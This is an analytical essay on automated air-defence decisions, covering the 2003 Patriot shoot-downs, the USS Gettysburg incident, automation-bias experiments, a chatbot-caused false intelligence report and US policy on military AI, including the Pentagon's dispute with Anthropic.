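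Satellites can detect the exhaust of a ballistic missile during the boost phase, while its engine is burning. The boost phase lasts about 110 to 300 seconds, according to slides from the Naval Postgraduate School. A missile with a range of 1,000 km then coasts for roughly seven and a half minutes. If a battery uses the satellite warning to point its radar and detects the missile at 300 km instead of 100, it has 68 seconds to launch an interceptor instead of about four. The warning also gives people time to take shelter, but someone still has to match the warning to the right track.

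Extra crews help against raids, because two crews that divide the tracks between them can make four ten-second decisions in 20 seconds. Extra crews don't add time to decide about any single missile, and they don't help if the launcher or the radar is the bottleneck.

According to *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), the most effective defence generally has several layers, with long-range interceptors first, then area defence, and finally short-range weapons and jamming close to the target. Layers reduce the number of missiles each crew has to face and make it safer to wait. In the earlier example, with 300 lives at risk on the ship and 290 on the airliner, the threshold for firing was 49%. If an inner layer would stop 80% of the threats that the outer crew let through, the expected loss from waiting falls to 60 lives and the threshold rises to 290 ÷ 350, or 83%, so the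 outer crew can hold fire on a doubtful track. However, the inner layer has the least time and so depends most on automation.

A layer of defence also cannot stop something that nobody detects. Anews cites The Atlantic's report that Pentagon leaders had rejected repeated recommendations to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East. The interceptors might have stopped other drones, but without better sensors they could not have saved the soldiers at Port Shuaiba.

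Closing the airspace gives a crew no more time against a missile, but it is the most reliable way to protect airliners, because it leaves none for the crew to misidentify. A government that plans to attack can close its airspace before it expects retaliation, which Iran failed to do in January 2020. If the government is taken by surprise, clearing the sky takes time, because an airliner may need half an hour or more to leave or land. Meanwhile, a crew that has heard only that the airspace is closed may treat every remaining aircraft as hostile. Closures also strand passengers and cost airlines money, so governments are reluctant to keep them in place through months of drone attacks. They also don't protect friendly military aircraft, which keep flying.

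### Threats too fast for a person to approve each shot

When a ship's own radar is the first to detect a supersonic missile, a person doesn't have time to consider each shot properly. Ten seconds is long enough to press a button but not to make independent checks. Against a longer-range ballistic missile, there may not be time even to press the button unless another sensor has given warning. In a dense raid, the crew may also run out of time against slower missiles and jet-powered drones, although it could have judged any one of them alone. In all these situations, people can still decide beforehand when the system may fire automatically, and at what.

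The fastest missiles are also the hardest to confuse with an airliner, since no airliner in service flies at close to 900 m/s. An armed force could restrict automatic fire to tracks that several radar measurements show moving faster than 500 m/s, and leave decisions about slower tracks to people. That would exclude airliners as long as the measurements were right, but it would not protect a friendly fighter at very high speed or an aircraft near a false track. Hawley recounts that in 2003 electromagnetic interference gave a Patriot unit a false ballistic-missile track, and the unit shot down a Navy F-18.

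The speed limit would also exclude subsonic missiles and jet-powered drones, which fly at speeds airliners reach between take-off and cruise. If dozens of these weapons arrive together near an open airport, the crew can't judge every track in time, and the system can't identify the airliners by speed alone.

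## How people supervise a system that recommends firing

A crew with a full minute to judge a target may still not question the system's label. Trained soldiers were supervising the Patriot units that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Military inquiries examined both losses, and Hawley later studied them for the U.S. Army.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend, at about 5,500 metres. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards them. They interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence,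 as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer had followed its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which the Tornado's flight path matched as the aircraft began to descend. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board wanted narrower criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought that the computer would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited to fire, because the flight path was changing.

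The Tornado's IFF set had passed a check before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the set replied to any interrogation during the mission, in Mode 4 or any other mode. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might also have prevented replies in Mode 1.

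The battery's missing communications equipment may explain the missing codes. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would also have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its battalion headquarters, not that the computer chose its own targets. A Brookings article about AI repeats the word and argues that automation was probably enough on its own to cause the shooting. That goes further than the board, which listed eight contributory factors without ranking them and concluded that a single Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the shot.

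Automation shaped how the crew behaved. The board found that the soldiers were fully trained, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as inexperienced. The problem was that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

### An F/A-18 and the order to get ready

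After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries therefore put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This meant that an order to return a launcher to "ready" could also start a launch.

On 2 April a Patriot unit's computer displayed a false ballistic-missile track caused by radar interference. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's control centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its own seeker, which detected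 a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American research organisation, described the event differently in 2019. In the passage that Brookings quotes, the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's account, the only human decision was to get ready, and the man who made it did not expect it to cause a launch.

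Hawley's account deserves more weight because he studied the shootings for the Army and explains the launch step by step, whereas the CNA sentence only summarises the operator's behaviour. However, he was not a neutral observer, since he had been warning against Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, and he published this account 14 years after the event. CNA may have regarded the order to "ready" as the approval, in which case the two accounts describe the same act. A log of the commands entered at each console could resolve the discrepancy.

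The accounts suggest different remedies. If an operator approved a recommendation without checking it, he needed better training or a reason to look at other evidence. If the director didn't know that "ready" meant "fire", a warning on the display might have been enough. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not destroyed the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

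### Why the crews did not intervene

Hawley was not surprised by either shoot-down. After the 1991 Gulf War, there were anecdotal reports of near misses in which Patriot had misclassified friendly aircraft, but the Army then shortened the training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research on automation implied for air defence. An officer who read it after the 2003 war told him it had predicted everything that happened.

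His diagnosis begins with the operator's job, which becomes monitoring when a computer does most of the work. The operator has little to do but must stay alert for an event that almost never comes, and people are bad at this. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators during the Second World War, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. A Patriot operator who notices something odd also has to work out what the computer has been doing before judging whether to interrupt it.

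In automatic mode, a crew could intervene at only a few points, which made the system harder to interrupt. An operator could not easily take back one part of the decision, such as identifying a doubtful track, and leave the rest to the computer. A supervisor can make better use of a system that pauses at the doubtful step and prompts him for input.

The Army advised crews to trust the system, which discouraged them from interrupting it at all, and each uneventful month seemed to confirm the advice. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own inquiry criticised as "rote drills". These certified soldiers to join a crew without teaching them to recognise situations the drills did not cover.

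American policy already required "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley says that nobody had clearly defined this, and that developers and commanders treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This seems at odds with his call for longer and better training, but the two are compatible if training reduces the failures without ending them.

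Hawley doesn't oppose automation. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who distrust the computer and try to control every step.

### What the Army changed

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn to check a track's label by querying the computer. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

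The Army also restricted the automatic mode. An Army manual cited by Brookings allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. The computer still detects and tracks the target, but a person decides whether and when to fire. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose either mode and usually chooses automatic.

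This rule protects an aircraft only if the system has recognised it as an aircraft. In 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and when it launched the interceptor that hit the F/A-18, it had labelled the target a ballistic missile. Automatic fire is still normal against both kinds of target. The rule is more useful when the system labels an airliner a fighter, because a person would then have to approve the shot.

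### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The two aviators in one jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and rescuers picked them up. The crew of the other lit their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

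The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect cruise missiles. The Truman's strike group had shot down two of them and two attack drones around that time, according to an American official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Houthis had answered an American attack sooner than the crew expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. That change surprised the ship's captain, who called his superiors about it.

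#### The fault that the watch did not know about

The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently. The screen showed stale replies, and the system did not match some replies to tracks. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also broken down repeatedly and was out for about three hours that evening. According to The Washington Times (2025), while the jets were returning, a new team took over in the ship's combat information centre who did not know that IFF was faulty. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Some of the crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

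A hidden IFF fault makes silence weaker evidence that a contact is a missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that IFF normally gets an answer from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friend (1 ÷ 0.02), and a crew should take it seriously. If a fault cuts the answers from friends to 50%, silence is only twice as likely from a missile (1 ÷ 0.5). The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who doesn't know about the fault will still assume the 98% rate and, even with sound reasoning, overestimate how strongly silence points to a missile.

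Other sources that might have corrected the error were also limited. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An airborne early-warning aircraft also had radar trouble. Investigators still found that the operators had "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. Heavy redactions make it hard to judge how clear those signs were at the time.

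The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew did not take part in planning that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and, aboard the Gettysburg, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

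#### The captain's decision

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him understand it again. The investigators also found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk from faulty equipment and inexperienced teams.

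The captain left the ship about a month later. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, while Air Force Times and The War Zone write that the Navy relieved him. The Navy has not published what disciplinary action it took.

According to the finding, the captain could have understood the faults and his team's weaknesses and reduced them, which makes it a harsher judgement than it first looks. It is fair to expect that of a captain over several weeks, but much less fair to expect it in the last minute, when his operators sincerely believed that IFF was working. He was responsible for the decision, but a different captain with the same screens and advisers might well have made it too.

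People outside the ship were also slow to intervene. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and a Navy lawyer aboard the carrier noticed that the supposed missile was a friendly track. The battle watch captain, who supervised the strike group's operations, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

#### Repairs

Navy officials told reporters that the problem between IFF and Aegis affected other ships. Since the shooting, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. It has not published tests showing how much either has reduced the risk.

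A month before the shooting, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita argued in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the Army's use of Patriot was biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis towards the human. The Gettysburg case doesn't refute this, since one failure in more than a year of fighting is little evidence of which practice is safer. But it does show that a service can keep people firmly in charge and still leave them dependent on equipment that has failed without their noticing.

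### Kuwait and the readiness to blame AI

When Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, some commentators blamed AI. Later reports blamed a Kuwaiti pilot and suggest that he expected an attack and misidentified the jets. No official inquiry is known to have published a finding about the cause.

Those reports don't entirely rule out that software played a part. A command system might have labelled the jets hostile and passed that label to the pilot over a data link. An investigator who blamed a neural network would have to show that one was in use, that it produced the label and that the pilot relied on it. Nobody has publicly shown any of these. The Tornado and the Gettysburg's target were lost without any known involvement of a neural network, though AI may seem a likely culprit because armed forces talk so much about adopting it.

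### Experiments on following and ignoring advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, which accident reports cannot do because investigators study only the cases that ended badly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The participants judged from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, and how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

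In an experiment with members of the public, those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected how much they relied on the advice. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could be worse than none. But the experiment looked at general knowledge of AI, and didn't test knowledge of when one particular system fails, which a Patriot operator needs.

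*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested people on a task closer to a decision to fire. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about half of their final ones were. The pictures passed so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt themselves, as an operator looking at an ambiguous track would.

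People can also fail to act because a computer has not prompted them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events that needed attention. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

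Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. This is strong evidence that putting a qualified person in charge does not by itself provide an independent check, even in a job that people practise every day.

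The effect of time pressure is not entirely consistent. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The experts formed an opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an air-defence operator usually sees the system's label first.

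People also often trust automated aids too little. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had nearly 275 students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. The students tended to rely on themselves even when an aid would have done better, and were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues think people expect machines to be perfect and lose faith when they see one make a mistake. Similarly, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting program make errors were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person.

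In air defence, dismissing a correct warning could be as deadly as automation bias. An operator who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a week may also dismiss a warning of a real missile. Telling crews to trust the computer less doesn't solve the problem, because they may then dismiss true alarms too, such as the nine that the classifier in the earlier example raised alongside 41 false ones. The approval rates in the table are invented.

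| How the operator treats alarms | Shots at real threats | Shots at friendly aircraft | Share of shots at real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| Rejects half of them at random | 4.5 | 20.5 | 18% |
| Checks another source, then approves 95% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 8.6 | 4.1 | 68% |

The operator who rejects alarms at random shoots at fewer friendly aircraft, but he lets half the missiles through and is no better at telling aircraft from missiles. To do better, he needs information that the computer's label does not contain.

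### A false report about a Chinese ship

A case from the spring of 2026 shows how a check can help when there is time for one. During the war with Iran, an analyst at the American special operations command for the Pacific used an AI chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, according to the CNN investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

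According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

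The account depends on CNN's unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is unclear what checks the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence. It is also unclear what prompted the late review. If the review was routine, the checks worked, though much later than they should have. If it happened only because one official was suspicious, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

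A chatbot summarising documents has little in common with a radar classifier, but their errors can spread in the same way. Once the claim was in a standard report, its readers could not tell that it came from a chatbot. A track labelled "hostile" on one ship can likewise reach another without any sign of how weak the evidence was. The officials caught the mistake by going back to the underlying material, which they had time to do because a cargo ship takes hours or days to get anywhere. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute and no direct link to its headquarters.

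### Training, displays and a second check

Training helps most when it shows people the system's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of checking too little but does not eliminate it.

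Hawley similarly wants crews to practise on "tough cases" and learn when to trust the system. For a neural network, instructors could use recordings that the network has mislabelled in testing, such as airliners turning sharply after take-off. They would have to mix in real threats that look suspicious, or crews might learn to reject alarms. They would also have to repeat the training whenever developers retrain the network. The crew of a ship like the Gettysburg would also need to practise with the carrier and aircraft it defends, because practising only on its own consoles would not teach it what a normal return flight to that carrier looks like.

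A change to a display can be quicker and more reliable, especially if the error came from confusion about what the system was doing. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the director needed to know that the batteries were in automatic mode and that his order would fire a missile. The software could have shown him the track and prompted him to confirm the launch. On the Gettysburg, the new watch would have seen a prominent warning that IFF was unreliable even if the old watch forgot to mention it. Software can produce such a warning if it regularly interrogates known friendly aircraft and counts the replies.

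Designers also have to decide whether software should recommend an action or only organise the evidence. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people choose which units should engage which targets. Reliable automation made them faster. When a generally reliable system gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more among people given a recommended choice than among people given only organised information. This supports showing air-defence operators facts they can check, such as a track's climb or civil code, beside the label or instead of it. Operators then need more time to reach a conclusion, so this suits a slow track better than a supersonic missile.

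It also helps to tell people how reliable the system is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested an aid that, like IFF, could recognise only friends and labelled everyone else "unknown". Participants adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots in a flight simulator a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. A neural network's confidence score could help in this way only if it were well calibrated.

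A display can also withhold the label until the operator has made a judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people using an AI system to choose healthier meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. An operator with ten seconds to decide cannot spend five of them on an independent guess, but the delay seems well worth it when there are several minutes and the aircraft could be an airliner.

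A second person is most useful if they have different information and the power to stop the shot. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the best-informed people were the jets' crews, who could see the missile coming. A standing rule could require a ship to hold fire as soon as anyone on an authenticated channel reports that it is shooting at friendly forces, without waiting for a superior's order. Such a rule might have worked too late to save the first jet, which was hit within about a minute of the second launch. An enemy who broke into the channel could also send a false report to protect a real missile.

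A check before launch would protect more aircraft. One crew member could have the sole task of looking for evidence that a target is friendly or civilian, by asking the carrier which jets have yet to land or an airport which flights have just left. He should start from their answers rather than the computer's label, so that he doesn't end up looking for reasons to agree with it. The commander who writes the crew's orders should decide whether they may fire if the link to the carrier or the airport fails.

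## Who hands over the decision to fire, and what rules limit it

In automatic mode, the last human decision to fire may come hours before the shot. Suppose the battery near the ridge expects missiles overnight. At 01:50 its commander permits automatic fire between 02:00 and 04:00, in the northern half of the battery's sector, at tracks that the system classifies as ballistic or anti-radiation missiles. If the system fires at 02:40, he has chosen the area, the period and the class of target, but not the individual target.

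The operator also depends on choices other people made. Higher headquarters decided whether he could use the mode, and engineers decided what counts as a missile, though if the classifier is a neural network, nobody wrote that criterion down. He can still stop a launch if he notices a mistake in time.

### How the human role narrowed

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range "close-in" weapons, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. To estimate how much room each system leaves for a person to act, they recorded how quickly it can fire in automatic mode after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once.

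Five of the close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds. Russia's S-400, in service since 2007, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing an Indian anti-missile system said it was so automated that it might need a person only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of software upgrades have turned operators from controllers into monitors, whose job is both minimal and impossibly complex.

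The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. Much of it comes from manufacturers, who have reason to exaggerate, and Bode and Watts call the entries indicative. They also note that rules of engagement are largely hidden from outsiders and that armed forces may leave automatic features switched off. A crew whose system can fire in six seconds may still take a minute over each target. Some close-in weapons could already fire automatically around 1980, so the human role in them was small from the start. The gradual narrowing of the human role is best documented for Patriot. But an upgrade to the French Crotale system gave operators more information by adding an infrared camera that lets them see what a radar contact is.

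Bode and Watts argue that this practice has set a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate. In their view, states have tacitly accepted that operators can do little more than watch. Such a norm could undermine any treaty that requires "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

Widespread practice alone doesn't establish a norm, because states might automate out of necessity and regret it. There should also be signs that people consider the practice proper, and there are such signs for automated shots at missiles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them.

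The evidence for a norm that accepts a passive operator is much weaker for shots at aircraft. After the 2003 shootings, the U.S. Army required crews to engage aircraft manually, which is hard to reconcile with such a norm. Bode and Watts regard such reforms as tactical changes that left the spread of automation unquestioned. They are right that the spread continued, but a ban on automatic fire at aircraft is a substantial limit. They also chose their five shoot-downs because control had failed, so their study cannot show how often control fails.

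The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead sees the same practice as evidence of limits that states already impose on themselves. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. In almost all cases an operator supervises and can intervene. Existing practice therefore supports a norm that permits supervised automatic fire at missiles. It does not show that states accept such fire at aircraft, although a government that wanted to go further could cite it as a precedent.

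### The case for handing over the decision

Saturation attacks are the best argument for automatic fire. When missiles arrive faster than a crew can judge them, a system that waits for approval will let some through. But the crew won't have time to veto shots either, so its supervision provides very little protection against mistakes. The defenders then rely on the classifier alone during jamming and heavy clutter, the conditions for which its developers probably have the fewest recordings. A captain may still be right to accept this if the alternative is losing the ship, but he has to justify it by the classifier's measured error rate, not by the presence of an operator.

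Jamming can also cut communications between a weapon and the person who controls it. If the weapon may never fire without permission, an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. But the lost link may also have carried the flight plans and neighbouring tracks that would have corrected a wrong label. A battery that loses contact with headquarters still has its own crew and can stay in semi-automatic mode. An interceptor drone has nobody aboard, but its commander can restrict it to a target that a person assigned before the link failed. It will then not attack any other drone it meets.

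Crews also make errors, as the sailors on the Vincennes did. No known public study has tested whether a classifier given the same evidence would make fewer errors with airliners. If it did, requiring a crew's approval could lead to more deaths, especially if operators mostly overruled correct labels. But delegating the decision to the system also removes the chance that someone will use information it lacks, such as a call from the airport.

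Some military planners also fear that an opponent will act faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 as saying that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The argument is weaker for air defence than for attack, because automating an enemy's launches does not make its missiles fly faster. Automation might let the enemy launch more missiles and time them better, but the saturation argument already covers that. If both sides automate, one false track could also start an exchange of fire that neither government chose. And if each side automates because the other has, the argument gives neither a reason to stop.

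All four arguments are much stronger for a missile closing on a ship than for an unidentified aircraft in airspace that airliners use. A supersonic missile may leave the crew only ten seconds for judgement, but it flies too fast to be an airliner. The late airliner from behind the ridge leaves the air-defence crew about three minutes. If automatic fire saves ten seconds of human judgement, it saves less than 6% of that time, and the crew loses its chance to check the flight list or call the airport, the checks most likely to save the people on board.

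Subsonic cruise missiles fall between these cases. If many of them approach an open airport together, either firing automatically or waiting could kill large numbers of people.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out a strategy to accelerate American dominance in military AI in a 9 January memorandum to senior leaders and commanders. The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It also requires contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language, Defense One (2026) reported.

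The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centred on that language. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's language model, Claude, on classified networks, and Anthropic refused to drop two exclusions from its terms, covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partially autonomous weapons vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

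Pentagon officials said they did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support, because commanders need to know that software will be available in a crisis. According to The Washington Post, officials had asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. They claimed that Amodei told them to call him. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to Claude's use in missile defence.

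On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The dispute bears only indirectly on the late airliner, because a battery would more likely use a small network trained on radar data than a general-purpose language model. But any developer of such a network could face the same question. The developer may know better than the buyer how often the network fails, but the buyer has a better idea of the harm a failure to fire would do. A contract that specified a maximum error rate for each use, and how to measure it, would address reliability more directly than a general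 exclusion or permission.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Patriot and Phalanx can do both in automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if "AI" excludes their older, rule-based automation. The revised doctrine describes a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

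Hegseth has also pressed for faster approval of counter-drone weapons. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, he told officials to treat delay as a risk and to reuse test results from other parts of the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

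This makes sense for a jammer that works the same way everywhere. But a neural network's test results from a desert base may not hold beside a busy airport, and someone has to decide whether retraining counts as a material change. According to the department's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials had deadlines for shaping it.

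Interceptor drones create similar pressure because there are many of them. If one operator controlled seven, as VARTA plans, and all seven needed approval within the same half-minute, the operator would have about four seconds for each. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that patrols an area and chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon, but locking on to a target assigned by a person does not by itself make a drone one. Advertising often blurs this distinction. If a drone has a camera, it may capture a close view of the target before impact, and the drone can break off. This is a safety advantage if its software can recognise a light aircraft or a helicopter.

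### Distinction, precautions and civil aircraft

The laws of war treat defensive fire as an attack, so the rules on attacks apply to an air defence battery as well as to a bomber. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. They must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and stopping the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The law does not require certainty, so a crew that makes the feasible checks and still makes a reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken it. The number of feasible checks depends on the time available, and is far greater in three minutes than in ten seconds.

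For automatic fire, the ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Because the commander does not know which target the system will strike, he must assess in advance every strike it could make anywhere in the area while it is active. This reading of the law is demanding, since no one can list everything that might fly through a sector in two hours. The assessment is more practical if the area is small, the period is short and no civil aircraft are present, and the ICRC wants a treaty to impose those conditions.

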